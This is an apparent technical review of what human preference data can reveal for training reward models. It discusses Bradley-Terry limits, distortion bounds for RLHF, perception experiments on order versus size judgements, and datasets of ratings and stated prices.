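Whitfill and Slocum argue that training does force such choices. They tracked 100 validation examples during a DPO run and found that the loss on 27% of them ended up higher than at the start, even though the overall loss fell. This is suggestive, but a higher loss only means that the policy leans less towards the preferred answer than it did. The policy may still write an equally good answer when a user asks.

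The theorem also assumes that each comparison always records the better answer, with no informative noise. Whitfill and Slocum present it as covering RLHF and DPO, but those methods use the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates score gaps from how often raters disagree. Suppose the developer who cares more about eggs has a gap of 3 on the egg question and 1 on the tax question, while the other has the reverse. If both choose with logistic noise and the same known sensitivity, the first picks the better egg answer 95% of the time and the better tax answer 73% of the time. For the second, the percentages are swapped. Repeated choices would then distinguish the two developers.

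Whitfill and Slocum argue that how often people choose one text over another is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone would choose a text without an obvious spelling mistake over the same text with it, and accurate medical advice over dangerous advice. The rates are about the same, although the medical error matters far more.

The spelling example seems to illustrate the problem well. A choice rate depends on both how easy a difference is to see and how much it matters. If sensitivity can vary between prompts this way, the two-prompt proof also works for noisy choices, because choice rates determine only the product of gap and sensitivity.

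Their positive theorem replaces choices with amounts of money. Let the data record, for every prompt and every pair of answers, how much the developer would pay to replace one answer with the other. An algorithm fits scores whose gaps match these payments, then picks the available model with the highest average score. Whitfill and Slocum prove that this always finds the model the developer prefers. They also work out how much freedom the scores have. Two rewards express the same preferences between models exactly when

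$$r'(x,y)=a\,r(x,y)+b(x), \qquad a>0.$$

The zero point b(x) can differ between prompts, but the unit a must be the same for all of them. Money provides this shared unit if utility is linear in money, so that a developer's last dollar is worth as much to her as her first. Otherwise her payments aren't proportional to the gaps. A developer who has $100 and values money by its logarithm would pay $63 for an improvement worth 1 and $86 for an improvement worth 2. She still pays more for the larger improvement, but only 1.4 times as much instead of twice as much. The distortion would be negligible for improvements worth a few cents.

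Whitfill and Slocum also collected stated payments from human raters, but both theorems concern only the developer's preference. Combining many people's preferences raises a further difficulty.

### People who want different things

Suppose that 60% of users prefer answer A to answer B by 2, and 40% prefer B to A by 5. Each user chooses according to the logistic curve. A's supporters pick A 88% of the time and B's supporters pick A 0.7% of the time, so the pooled rate for A is

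$$0.6\times 0.881+0.4\times 0.007\approx 0.53.$$

A Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices scores A slightly higher than B, by 0.12. But B's average utility is higher by 0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 2, or 0.8. If the aim is to serve users well on average, the reward model ranks A and B in the wrong order.

This happens because the logistic curve flattens out. A user who prefers B by 3 already picks it 95% of the time, so a preference of 5 can raise that rate very little. Collecting more choices wouldn't correct the error, because A would also win 53% of the time if every user preferred it by 0.12, and in that case A would be the better answer on average. Halpern and colleagues explain that pooled choice rates can hide the better answer in this way unless the link function is a straight line.

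Average utility also requires that one person's 5 be in the same unit as another person's 2. B's supporters might instead prefer B by only 1 and be five times as sensitive. Their choices would be the same, but A would have the higher average, by 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8. Even with a complete record of each person's choice rates, we couldn't tell which description is right. Analyses of average utility usually avoid the problem by assuming that everyone has the same sensitivity.

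The pooled ranking does have a meaning of its own. Siththaranjan and co-authors observed in 2023 that RLHF ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who introduced it in the 18th century. Here, an answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics back to Zermelo and give a short proof. At the lowest possible Bradley-Terry loss, every answer's average predicted win rate equals its actual average win rate:

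$$\text{Borda}(y)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big],$$

where z is a random alternative from the comparison data. The right-hand side rises with the score r(y), so an answer with a higher Borda score must have a higher reward. The result assumes unlimited data and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer, but people's choices don't have to follow the Bradley-Terry model.

Because the Borda score depends on the alternatives, adding an answer can reverse the order of two others. Suppose 60% of users rank A above B above C and 40% rank B above C above A, where C is a slightly worse version of B and nobody makes mistakes. If developers compare only A and B, A wins 60% of the time and its best-fitting score is 0.41 higher than B's. If they also collect comparisons with C, equally often for each pair, A still wins 60% of its comparisons, but B wins 70% because it always beats C.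 B's best-fitting score is now 0.31 higher than A's, although no user's preferences have changed.

Developers can change the result again by processing the labels differently. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many majority contests each one wins, which puts A first again.

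Borda count tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate. A developer may well want that, but it's a choice about whom to satisfy, and calling the top answer "preferred" makes that choice easy to miss. A shared reward function also doesn't always follow the Borda order. Halpern and colleagues describe a result by Ge and co-authors showing that a reward model that takes a weighted sum of fixed features can rank answer A below answer B even when every annotator prefers A.

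### How much average utility the choices can lose

Gölz and colleagues use a ratio they call distortion to measure how much utility is lost by learning from pooled comparisons. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the trained policy's average utility, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility they could have had.

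They assume that utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. All users share one sensitivity β, which is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. The 60/40 population fits these assumptions with β = 5. A's supporters value A at 0.4 and B at 0, while B's supporters value A at 0 and B at 1. Average utility is 0.24 for A and 0.40 for B, so choosing A instead of B lowers it by a factor of 1.67.

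If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$D(\beta)=\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many possible answers. The bound is about 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5 at β = 10. To prove it, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which a small minority gives one special answer a utility of 1 and everything else 0. The majority gives the special answer 0 and each of the others a slightly positive utility. They then adjust the sizes of the groups until every answer wins exactly half of its comparisons. The logistic curve is steepest at zero, so the majority's mild preferences count for more than their size warrants, and the special answer ends up with D(β) times the average utility of any other. Since every comparison is a coin flip, no method can tell which answer is special.

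More consistent users make the bound worse, because their choices reveal less about the strength of their preferences. As β approaches zero, the bound falls to 1. But in the guarantee that Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) give in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, the error from a limited number of comparisons grows as β shrinks.

Nash learning from human feedback reaches the bound exactly. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in more than half of comparisons, so it never reduces people's choices to a single score. RLHF does worse. Without a limit on drift, its worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and at most D(β)². With a limit, Gölz and colleagues found cases where the distortion grows exponentially with β. They treat DPO as equivalent to RLHF in their analysis.

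The exponential example has three answers. Most users like answer c best and get a little utility from a, while a tiny minority likes only b. Nearly all comparisons involve c, and b does slightly better against it than a does because the minority prefers b to c. The reward model therefore ranks b above a. This would do no harm if the policy could give c, but the starting model almost never writes c, and the limit on drift from that model keeps c rare. That leaves a and b, and the policy ends up giving b, which only the minority likes.

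The example depends on comparison data that look very different from the starting model's answers. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues address this question for RLHF with reward clipping, which limits extreme scores, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a 2026 reply that shares an author with the original paper. In what they call a representative regime, distortion is proportional to βB, apart from logarithmic factors. B bounds the natural logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the starting model's output, so a ratio of 1,000 corresponds to B = 6.9. Distortion could grow exponentially with β only if B also grew roughly exponentially, which would require an extreme mismatch between the data and the model's output.

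When the data and the starting model match, Oko and colleagues find a distortion of order β, the lowest possible up to a constant factor. A plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the resulting model as "nearly as useful on average as the best possible model". That claim is stronger than the bound supports, because the best possible model could still be several times as useful on average when β is large. The reply considerably weakens the case against RLHF. It also suggests collecting comparisons between answers that the starting model wrote, as a precaution.

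Asking each person for more than one comparison can also help. A 50% choice rate might come from users who are all indifferent or from two camps with strong opposing preferences, and one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can reveal the mix of user types, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Developers could then optimise average utility or a measure that gives more weight to the worst-off users.

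Another option is Brodkey and colleagues' method, which trains one policy that can respond differently to different groups of users, even when the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person and measuring utility with held-out ratings. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning. They also prove that a group's distortion approaches 1 as the number of comparisons grows, if almost everyone in the group has the same favourite answer and the limit on drift allows the policy to give it every time.

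## Vision experiments on qualitative and metric judgements

Psychologists have studied whether an observer can be right about which part of an object is nearer but wrong about how much nearer it is. They can check both judgements by measuring the object. These experiments are useful here because they separate a person's sense of order from their sense of size, and because researchers have argued at length about how to test each one. They are not evidence about reward models, because there is no measured object to check a preference against.

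### Properties that survive a distortion

In 1872 the mathematician Felix Klein proposed classifying geometric properties by the transformations that leave them unchanged, much as Stevens later classified scales. *The many facets of shape* (Todd and Petrov, 2022) uses an extended version of Klein's hierarchy to describe what people see. The changes allowed in each row of the table include those in the rows above it.

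| Permitted changes | Properties that stay the same |
|---|---|
| Moving, turning and mirroring | Lengths and angles |
| Enlarging evenly in all directions | Angles and ratios of lengths |
| Stretching in one direction, and shearing | Parallel lines and ratios of lengths along them |
| Projecting in perspective | Straight lines |
| Bending and stretching without tearing | Connections between parts, number of holes |

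Metric properties are lengths, angles and ratios between lengths in different directions, such as an object's depth-to-width ratio. Qualitative properties include how parts connect, whether an edge is straight and whether a surface bulges outwards or inwards. Which of two points is nearer also counts as qualitative because any monotone transformation of depth preserves it, although the table has no row for it.

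Suppose three points on a vase lie 2, 3 and 6 cm behind its front. An observer who sees only 70% of the true depth sees them at 1.4, 2.1 and 4.2 cm. She sees them in the right order, and the third point still looks three times as far back as the first. But if the vase is as deep as it is wide, its depth looks only 70% as large as its width.

A shear can even reverse the depth order of two points, because it adds an amount to each point's depth that depends on the point's sideways position. If every centimetre to the right adds half a centimetre of depth, and the first point is 4 cm to the right of the second, the first appears 4 cm back and the second 3 cm, which reverses their order. Geometers call both stretches and shears affine, a broader use of the word than for scores on a single scale.

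### Which point is nearer, and by how much

In one common task, observers look at a picture of a curved surface with two dots on it and say which dot is nearer. After they have judged many pairs, the researcher computes the surface that best fits their answers. Todd and Petrov report that observers answer quickly and confidently, and that repeating the task gives almost the same surface. One session's surface typically accounts for more than 97% of the variation in the other's (R² > 0.97). Observers are similarly consistent when they tilt a small disc until it seems to lie flat on the surface. But the surfaces computed from either task are typically stretched or sheared in depth compared with the real one.

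Each observer's judgements are therefore more consistent than accurate. Some of the errors may be about which dot is nearer, since a shear can reverse that order, and observers are slower and less accurate when a peak or a hollow lies between the two dots. Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because an observer who always called the lower dot nearer would give the same answers every time without having seen the surface.

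Reichel, Todd and Yilmaz (1995) marked two pairs of points on shaded or textured surfaces and asked observers which pair differed more in depth. Under Suppes and Winet's axioms, such comparisons would determine a scale up to the choice of zero and unit. The observers were poor at them, with Weber fractions (the smallest proportional differences they could reliably notice) 10 to 100 times those found for other kinds of sensory discrimination. Someone who can just tell a 102 mm line from a 100 mm line has a Weber fraction of 2%. If it were ten times as large, she would need a 120 mm line. A uniform stretch in depth can't explain the result, because it doesn't change which of two depth differences is larger.

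Judgements of length show a similar pattern. In *The Visual Perception of Three-Dimensional Length* (Norman, Todd and colleagues, 1996), observers were very sensitive to small differences in length between lines that lay flat in front of them, but their thresholds were about ten times as high for lengths in three-dimensional space. The four experiments included real objects as well as computer displays.

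Todd and Petrov conclude from this literature that, with few exceptions, metric judgements show large systematic errors and are highly unreliable. Todd co-wrote many of the studies their review relies on, and other researchers dispute the conclusion.

### Noticing a change in shape

Another way to compare the two kinds of property is to alter an object and see whether people notice. It is hard to make the alterations equally large, because there is no obvious common scale for punching a hole in a figure and making it slightly wider.

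Todd, Weismantel and Kallie dealt with this problem in a 2014 experiment that Todd and Petrov describe. Observers had to detect four changes to a flat figure: a hole, a bend in a straight edge, a tilt that made parallel edges converge, and a change in aspect ratio. For each, the team found the threshold, the smallest change that observers detected 75% of the time, and expressed its size with nine measures of shape difference. On every measure, the threshold for the aspect ratio was 10 to 30 times that for the hole, and the other two thresholds fell in between.

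In an earlier experiment by Todd, Chen and Norman, observers wearing stereo equipment saw wire figures made of four line segments, at varying orientations, and had to tell a matching figure from a foil. The team made every foil by rotating one segment 40 degrees, so the physical change was the same each time.

| What the rotation changed | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Which segments met | Nearly 100% | 1 second |
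| Whether three segments lay in one plane | 90% | 2 seconds |
| Only lengths and angles | 80% | 3 seconds |

These differences are large, although observers who were 80% correct could still see some of the metric change. Both experiments support the view that people find metric properties hard to see, but they measure whether people notice a change, and noticing a hole does not involve ranking. Only the tasks with dots compare judgements of order with judgements of size.

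More recent work suggests that people see some qualitative features reliably even when the image changes a lot. Norman and Todd (2025), in *Qualitative shape from shading*, asked observers to mark the edges of bumps, or the lines of ridges and valleys, on shaded surfaces. Their marks closely followed where the surface curved most sharply, and changed little when the lighting changed.

### Why depth is hard to measure by eye

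People misjudge metric depth partly because images often don't determine it. The same shading fits a family of surfaces that differ by a stretch or a shear along the line of sight. Todd and Petrov show a normal head beside a sheared one, and the two look identical from the front even though the distortion is obvious from the side. Todd notes in *The visual perception of 3D shape* that people's errors tend to stay within a limited class of transformations, as one would expect if the errors come from this ambiguity.

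Seeing with two eyes adds information, but it doesn't give depth directly. Each eye has a slightly different view, and the difference between the views, called binocular disparity, is approximately

$$\text{disparity} \approx \frac{I\,d}{D^2},$$

where I is the distance between the eyes, d is the depth between two points and D is the distance to the object. Doubling D cuts the disparity to a quarter. An observer therefore has to know D to recover d. If she takes an object at 2 m to be at 1.6 m, she sees 64% of its depth and 80% of its width, so its depth-to-width ratio looks 20% too small. Choice rates leave a comparable ambiguity, since they determine only the product of a score gap and a rater's sensitivity.

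Yu, Todd and Petrov (2021), in *Failures of stereoscopic shape constancy over changes of viewing distance and size*, describe a 1991 demonstration by Johnston in which observers judged whether a cylinder was deeper or shallower than a perfectly round one. They were close to correct from about 1 m away, but cylinders looked too deep from half a metre and too shallow from 2 m. According to *New Approaches to 3D Vision*, such distortions persist when observers have other cues to depth.

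An observer's distortion of distance can depend on the question. *The visual perception of long outdoor distances* describes two outdoor experiments by Norman, Crabtree and colleagues. When two of the observers adjusted a large triangle until all its sides looked equal, their settings agreed with ordinary geometry. When the same two people matched a distance in depth to a distance across, about 6 m in depth looked equal to 4 m across, so a correction measured on one task would not suit the other.

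There is also good evidence that perceived depth can stay nearly constant as viewing distance changes. Guan and Banks (2016) found this in *Stereoscopic depth constancy* when they gave observers accurate versions of three cues to distance: the angle between the eyes, the focus of the lens and the vertical differences between the two eyes' images. Many experiments use flat screens, which get the focus cue wrong, so the equipment may cause some of the reported errors. Yu and colleagues doubt that the focus cue explains much, because a misleading one should flatten near objects most, whereas near objects usually look too deep. They add that real objects produce similar errors.

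### The case for accurate perception

Zygmunt Pizlo and his collaborators hold that people generally see the metric shapes of everyday objects correctly. A flat image could come from infinitely many three-dimensional objects, so they argue that the visual system chooses among them by applying constraints, above all symmetry. In *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception*, Pizlo and de Barros (2021) compare drawings of a transparent cube and a jagged line that joins the cube's corners in random order. People see the cube as three-dimensional, but not the line. They conclude from earlier experiments that people always see symmetrical objects as three-dimensional, and that the shape people see matches or nearly matches the real one.

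Beers and Pizlo (2024), in *Monocular reconstruction of shapes of natural objects from orthographic and perspective images*, tested the idea on cars, aeroplanes, chairs and beds. Three observers, one of them an author, looked with one eye at a still image of a reference object. They used two keys to stretch or squash a second, continuously rotating object beside it until its shape matched. Every shape the second object could take was symmetrical and could have produced the same image as the reference under a projection without perspective. The six conditions combined three kinds of object (natural objects, box-shaped objects and irregular symmetrical solids) with two kinds of projection, and each observer completed 100 trials in each condition.

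Beers and Pizlo measured each error as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the chosen and true aspect ratios. For natural objects, the median error ranged from 0.15 to 0.3, depending on the observer and the projection. Since 2^0.15 is 1.11 and 2^0.3 is 1.23, these are errors of about 11 to 23%. Beers and Pizlo call this performance "extremely good". Observers did about as well with the box-shaped objects and much worse with the irregular solids.

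Whether a median error of 23% is good depends on the purpose. An error of that size would make an object twice as long as it is wide look either 1.6 or 2.5 times as long, and half of the errors were larger. Even Todd and Petrov accept that people can roughly judge relative length, for example when deciding whether a couch will fit through a doorway. The two sides therefore differ partly over how much accuracy they expect.

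### Shortcuts

A more serious objection is that observers may not have needed the reference object. *Bilateral Symmetry Has No Effect on Stereoscopic Shape Judgments* (Yu, Petrov and Todd, 2021) criticises earlier experiments from Pizlo's side that also used a rotating adjustable object. In one of them, every available setting was symmetrical and the correct one was always the most compact, meaning it had the most volume for its surface area. An observer could ignore the reference, adjust the rotating object until it looked most compact, and score well. Yu and colleagues report that researchers reproduced the earlier results without showing any reference object.

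The 2024 experiment seems open to the same kind of objection. Stretching a box along a slanted direction generally makes its corners look skewed, and a rotating object shows its corners from many sides. An observer could therefore adjust a box until its corners look square, or a car until it looks like a normal car. This shortcut would explain why people did well with natural and box-shaped objects and badly with irregular ones, which Pizlo's theory also predicts. The high correlations between observers, 0.91 to 0.97 for natural and box-shaped objects, would not rule out the shortcut, because people using the same one would agree with one another.

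Beers and Pizlo did stop observers from taking a different shortcut, simply comparing two pictures. They made the adjustable object smaller and rotated it so that none of its views matched the reference image. They also doubt that anyone knows aeroplanes well enough to set a particular one's aspect ratio to within 23% from memory, and conclude that familiarity can't be the whole explanation. That doubt is reasonable, but it doesn't address square corners or other signs of regularity. They describe no trials without the reference object, which would have been the direct test.

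In experiments by Yu and colleagues, observers saw two many-sided solids side by side and stretched the left one in depth until its shape matched the right one. In the symmetrical condition, only the correct setting made the left object symmetrical, so observers could have ignored the right object and adjusted the left one until it looked symmetrical. But the left object stayed at 1.5 m while the right one appeared at 0.7, 1.5 or 2.3 m, so anyone who did this would have given the same answers at every distance.

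The observers' answers did change with distance. In one experiment, twelve people misjudged the depth of symmetrical objects in the usual way, although symmetry and binocular disparity together mathematically determine the correct shape. A follow-up study with thirteen people added asymmetrical versions, which the team made by moving every corner by about 10% of the object's size. Distance accounted for 63% of the variation in each person's settings, while symmetry and its interaction with distance together accounted for less than 1%. The data gave strong evidence against a medium-sized effect of symmetry and weaker evidence against a small one. Across the three distances, the chosen depth-to-width ratio varied by a factor of about 1.5 for some observers and by 3.5 to 5 for others.

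Sawada and Pizlo (2022) replied in *Testing a formal theory of perception is not easy* that Yu and colleagues had derived incorrect predictions from their models, so the experiments could neither reject nor support those models. Petrov, Yu and Todd (2022) answered in *Are Mirror-Symmetric Objects of Special Importance for 3D Shape Perception?* that the experiments tested the claim that people perceive mirror-symmetric objects correctly. If the predictions were wrong, the observers' errors would still count against this broader claim, because those errors don't depend on anyone's predictions. But a model in which symmetry helps under other conditions, such as viewing with one eye, could still be correct.

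The evidence makes it plausible that one person can judge order reliably but not size, at least for depth on nearby parts of a surface. It doesn't justify trusting every order judgement, and the results of Guan and Banks show that size judgements can be much better when the cues are good. Before concluding that a judge has either ability, a researcher has to show that the judge's answers depend on what she is supposed to judge. The same is true for people who rate how strongly they prefer one text to another, since a rater could base her answer on length alone, and no physical measurement would reveal the error.

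## What human raters of text can report

A text has no true depth to measure, so researchers can only compare raters' reports with one another or test how well a model trained on those reports performs. The reports take four common forms, shown here for egg answers A and B.

| Question | What the rater might do | What the result supports | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is better? | Pick A | The order of the two answers | Slight and strong preferences look the same |
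| How good is each? | Give A 4 points and B 3 | An order of answers, even across prompts if raters use the points consistently | Close answers tie, steps may be unequal and some raters are more lenient |
| How much better is it? | Call A "slightly better" | The order of the answers and a rough order of the gaps | There are few levels, and raters may draw the lines differently |
| What would you pay for the better one? | Say 20 cents | Ratios of gaps, if the prices are accurate and utility is linear in money | Raters spend no real money and may find the question hard |

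Unlike prices, ratings aren't designed to have equal steps. As Whitfill and Slocum point out, an answer rated 5 out of 5 isn't five times as good as one rated 1. The advantage of ratings is that the rater judges each answer against a description such as "mostly helpful". If raters apply the descriptions the same way to every prompt, a 4 for an answer about eggs and a 2 for an answer about taxes show that the egg answer is better, which raters can't show by only choosing between answers to the same prompt.

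### When comparing beats scoring

*When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah et al., 2014) analyses comparisons whose noise is normally distributed and scores that lie within a fixed range. How much a comparison reveals depends on the size of that range relative to the noise.

Suppose a rater scores two answers separately, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. When we subtract one score from the other to estimate the gap, the errors combine to a standard deviation of 0.71 points. If she compares the answers directly, she may perceive the gap more accurately, but she reports only its sign. For two equally good answers, the sign carries 2/π, or about 64%, of the information in the perceived gap. Comparing therefore gives more information than scoring if the error in the perceived gap has a standard deviation below 0.71 × √0.64, or about 0.56 points.

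Comparisons are best for separating answers of similar quality. Their advantage over scores shrinks as the gap in quality grows, and scores are better for answers that differ a lot. If the gap is twice the error in the comparison, the rater picks the better answer 98% of the time, and her choice carries only 13% of the information in the perceived gap. Comparing would then beat scoring only if the error were below 0.26 points.

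In simulations in *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026), comparisons alone, ratings alone and a mixture of the two recovered the true scores about equally well on the same budget, though comparisons did slightly better. All three approached a perfect result as the budget grew. The paper also describes a setting in which a mixture does better than either alone. But simulated raters answer as the model assumes, so the simulations can't show whether people use a rating scale consistently.

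### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin et al., 2025) compared ratings and preferences on real text by collecting both from people who saw the same prompt and the same two answers. Most datasets contain only ratings or only preferences, so a comparison between datasets also compares different prompts, answers and raters.

Raters first scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said whether one answer was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and explained why. They couldn't call the answers equally good, but they could say that neither was valid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

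The instructions tied each level of strength to a kind of difference. "Slightly better" was for matters of taste or minor differences in clarity and formatting, and raters who saw no other difference were told to prefer the shorter answer. "Much better" covered cases where one answer was correct and the other wasn't. A correct answer would therefore be rated "much better" than one with a wrong date, and also "much better" than one whose advice makes an egg explode. Such rules help raters agree, but the strength label then partly records which rule applied rather than how much the rater cared.

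Agreement was moderate before the team cleaned the data. They measured it with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree perfectly. Larger disagreements count more heavily. Kappa was 0.489 for the raw preferences, which code the six options from −3 to 3 without a zero. The team then took these steps:

1. For each pair, they kept the three most similar judgements. If four raters gave −3, −1, 2 and 3, they kept −1, 2 and 3.
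2. They dropped the pair if those three still differed by more than two points, as they do here. This removed 10% of the pairs.
3. They averaged the three judgements, rounded the result and dropped pairs that came out at 0, which were 22% of the samples.

Kappa rose to 0.843 after the first two steps and 0.878 after the third, compared with 0.791 for the helpfulness ratings in the earlier HelpSteer2 data. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of reliable data, but discarding the judgements that disagree most would raise kappa even if the raters had been careless. The raw kappa is therefore a better guide to how reliable one rater's report is.

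The cleaning also removes the disagreement that a Bradley-Terry model would use to learn the sizes of score gaps, since each remaining pair has a single agreed label. But it seems to help with ranking. A reward model trained on the cleaned data scored 93.7% on RewardBench. The score fell to 92.7% when the team kept the pairs with a wide spread, and to 92.3% when they also used every judgement.

Ratings and preferences agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.90 between the preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings. But the same raters gave both in one sitting, and someone who has just rated A as 4 and B as 2 will probably say that A is better, if only to be consistent. The disagreements are more informative. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is too coarse to separate close answers,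 and asking raters directly which answer is better can recover some of the order that the ratings miss.

The written explanations give some idea of what raters attended to. A language model classified 77.5% of the explanations as discussing helpfulness, 61.4% correctness and 23.6% verbosity. But an explanation may not give the real reason for a choice, since a rater who likes long answers may sincerely say that the longer one is more informative.

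### What each format taught a reward model

Wang and colleagues trained reward models on each kind of data, all starting from the language model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For the ratings, they trained a model by regression to predict the helpfulness score. For the preferences, they tried three losses, in which m is the stated strength of 1, 2 or 3 and d is the score gap between the chosen and rejected answers:

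$$\text{ordinary: } -\log\sigma(d),\qquad \text{margin: } -\log\sigma(d-m),\qquad \text{weighted: } -m\log\sigma(d).$$

The margin loss treats m as a distance, so a strong preference needs a larger score gap than a slight one to reach the same loss. In the weighted loss, m sets how much each pair counts, which has the same effect as putting a "much better" pair into the data three times.

| Training data and loss | RewardBench accuracy |
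|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings, regression | 93.0% |
| Preferences, ordinary loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, margin loss | 91.5% |
| Preferences, weighted loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then preferences with ordinary loss | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then preferences with margin loss | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then preferences with weighted loss | 93.7% |
| Ratings, then pairs computed from the ratings, with weighted loss | 92.9% |

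Ratings and preferences did about equally well once the loss used how strongly raters said they preferred an answer. Combining them did best, and the last row suggests that this is because direct comparisons add information the ratings lack. Pairs derived from the ratings added nothing to a model already trained on those ratings, while raters' own comparisons added 0.7 points.

These differences are small, and Wang and colleagues chose among saved versions of each model by their RewardBench scores, so a half-point gap could easily be luck. RewardBench also measures only whether a model scores the better answer higher. The results are therefore modest evidence that strength labels help a model learn the order of answers, but they don't show whether its score gaps match how strongly people prefer one answer to another.

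If raters choose A over B at the same rate whatever strength they state, weighting the loss by stated strength changes how much the pair counts in training but not the score gap that minimizes its loss. The margin loss favors larger gaps for stronger stated preferences, but it assumes that "much better" is three times "slightly better" and that one step equals one unit on the Bradley-Terry scale, neither of which the raters reported.

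The two kinds of model also give scores in very different ranges. Regression scores usually stay between 0 and 4, where each point has a description, so a developer can discard every answer below 3. The team's final Bradley-Terry model, with extrapolated weights, gave RewardBench answers scores from −33.5 to 2.7. Wang and colleagues call the regression scores well calibrated because they stay in range. Staying in range makes the scores easier to read, but it doesn't show that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4.

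### Naming a price

Whitfill and Slocum, whose theorem uses payments to measure score gaps, also built CardinalPrefs, a dataset of such payments for over 25,000 pairs of answers. The prompts and answers came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare language models, and from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. Five labelers, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, picked the better answer in each pair and typed the most they would pay to get it instead of the other.

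For some items, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asked labelers to value other improvements relative to it instead of in money. They pooled both kinds of answer and divided each labeler's numbers by their standard deviation, so that a person who names high prices doesn't dominate. Each training item had only one labeler, so a labeler with high prices might be generous or might have received more important pairs. The division loses some information because it treats both cases alike.

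The labelers estimated, without timing it, that naming a price made each item take about 6 to 10% longer. If that is roughly right, collecting prices adds little work. On a small separate set that several people labeled, their "congruence" was about 67%, but Whitfill and Slocum don't define the term. If it means picking the same answer, it is a little below the 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's contractors, and it doesn't show whether two people would name similar prices. The labelers also earned bonuses for congruence, which may have encouraged them to guess what others would say.

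To check the prices, Whitfill and Slocum drew one random item from the high-priced pairs and one from the low-priced pairs. In the high-priced pair, with a normalised price of 6.34, one answer listed common data structures and the other was just a spreadsheet error message. In the low-priced pair, at 0.13, both answers explained the term "nuclear family" correctly and the better one was more formal. Both prices make sense, but a rater who could only say "slightly better" or "much better" would also have distinguished the two pairs.

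In a more demanding check, Whitfill and Slocum tested whether prices contain information that choices don't. They trained one model on the prices and another on the choices alone, then used each model's score gaps to predict held-out prices. The model trained on prices had a 56% lower mean squared error. They conclude that prices carry information about preference strength that the Bradley-Terry model fails to recover from choices.

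Squared error depends on units. Suppose three held-out prices are 1, 2 and 3. A model with score gaps of 2, 4 and 6 has every ratio right, but its mean squared error is 4.67. A model that predicts 2 for every pair has an error of 0.67. Halving the first model's gaps would bring its error to 0, but its training on choices gave it no information about the labelers' unit.

Whitfill and Slocum did rescale the prices for training, so that their standard deviation matched that of Bradley-Terry scores. They don't say whether they did so for the error test, and matching the spread wouldn't be enough anyway. A model trained on squared error learns to predict small gaps when it is unsure, which lowers its error even if it can't tell which answer is better. Suppose every price is 1 and two models each pick the right answer 52% of the time:

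| Size of predicted gaps | Mean squared error | Reduction if gaps shrink to nearly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly 0 | 1.00 | None |
| 1, the same size as the prices | 1.92 | 48% |
| 1.17 | 2.28 | 56% |

A reduction of 56% can therefore come entirely from smaller predictions. An accuracy of 52% is realistic because both methods ranked only 51 to 52% of held-out pairs correctly in the main training run on CardinalPrefs. If Whitfill and Slocum used the models from that run for the error test, smaller predictions probably account for much of the improvement. A fairer test would use separate pairs to fit a multiplier for each model's predictions before measuring the error. It would also report the error from predicting 0 every time.

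The Bradley-Terry model assumes logistic noise in repeated choices between the same two answers, but it doesn't predict how true gaps are distributed across different pairs. If every pair in a dataset had a gap of exactly 1, the data could still fit the model perfectly, with raters choosing the better answer 73% of the time. Whitfill and Slocum therefore err when they also argue against the model on the grounds that the prices should follow a logistic distribution but have a sharper peak and thinner tails. Testing the model takes repeated choices, which can show whether gaps add up as it requires.

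The labelers also never had to pay the prices they named, and people tend to name higher prices when the question is hypothetical, which economists call hypothetical bias. Whitfill and Slocum acknowledge that real payments would be better, but cite a 2005 meta-analysis by Murphy and co-authors to support their view that the difference is usually not large. Dividing by a labeler's standard deviation removes the error if she doubles every price. If she doubles her prices for serious mistakes but not for wording, however, the ratios between gaps are wrong, and no change of unit can correct them.

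The labelers also had to price answers to questions that other people had asked. A labeler with no interest in data structures has to imagine what the answer would be worth to a person who asked, and a student and a professional programmer might put very different prices on it. Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work use a fixed budget or choices between lotteries. With a fixed budget, putting a high price on one improvement would at least leave less for the others.

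### Learning from the order of strength signals

Developers may not need to know exactly how strong each preference is if they can tell which of two preferences is stronger. Kaufmann and colleagues built ResponseRank to learn from these comparisons. It can use any signal that rises or falls with preference strength, such as how quickly a rater answers, how strongly she says she feels or how many other raters agree with her.

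Raw signals are hard to compare. A fast reader may take less time over a difficult choice than a slow reader takes over an easy one. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore group comparisons for which the signal should mean the same thing, such as all those by one rater on texts of similar length. Within each group, they rank the comparisons from strongest to weakest and ignore the sizes of the differences between signals.

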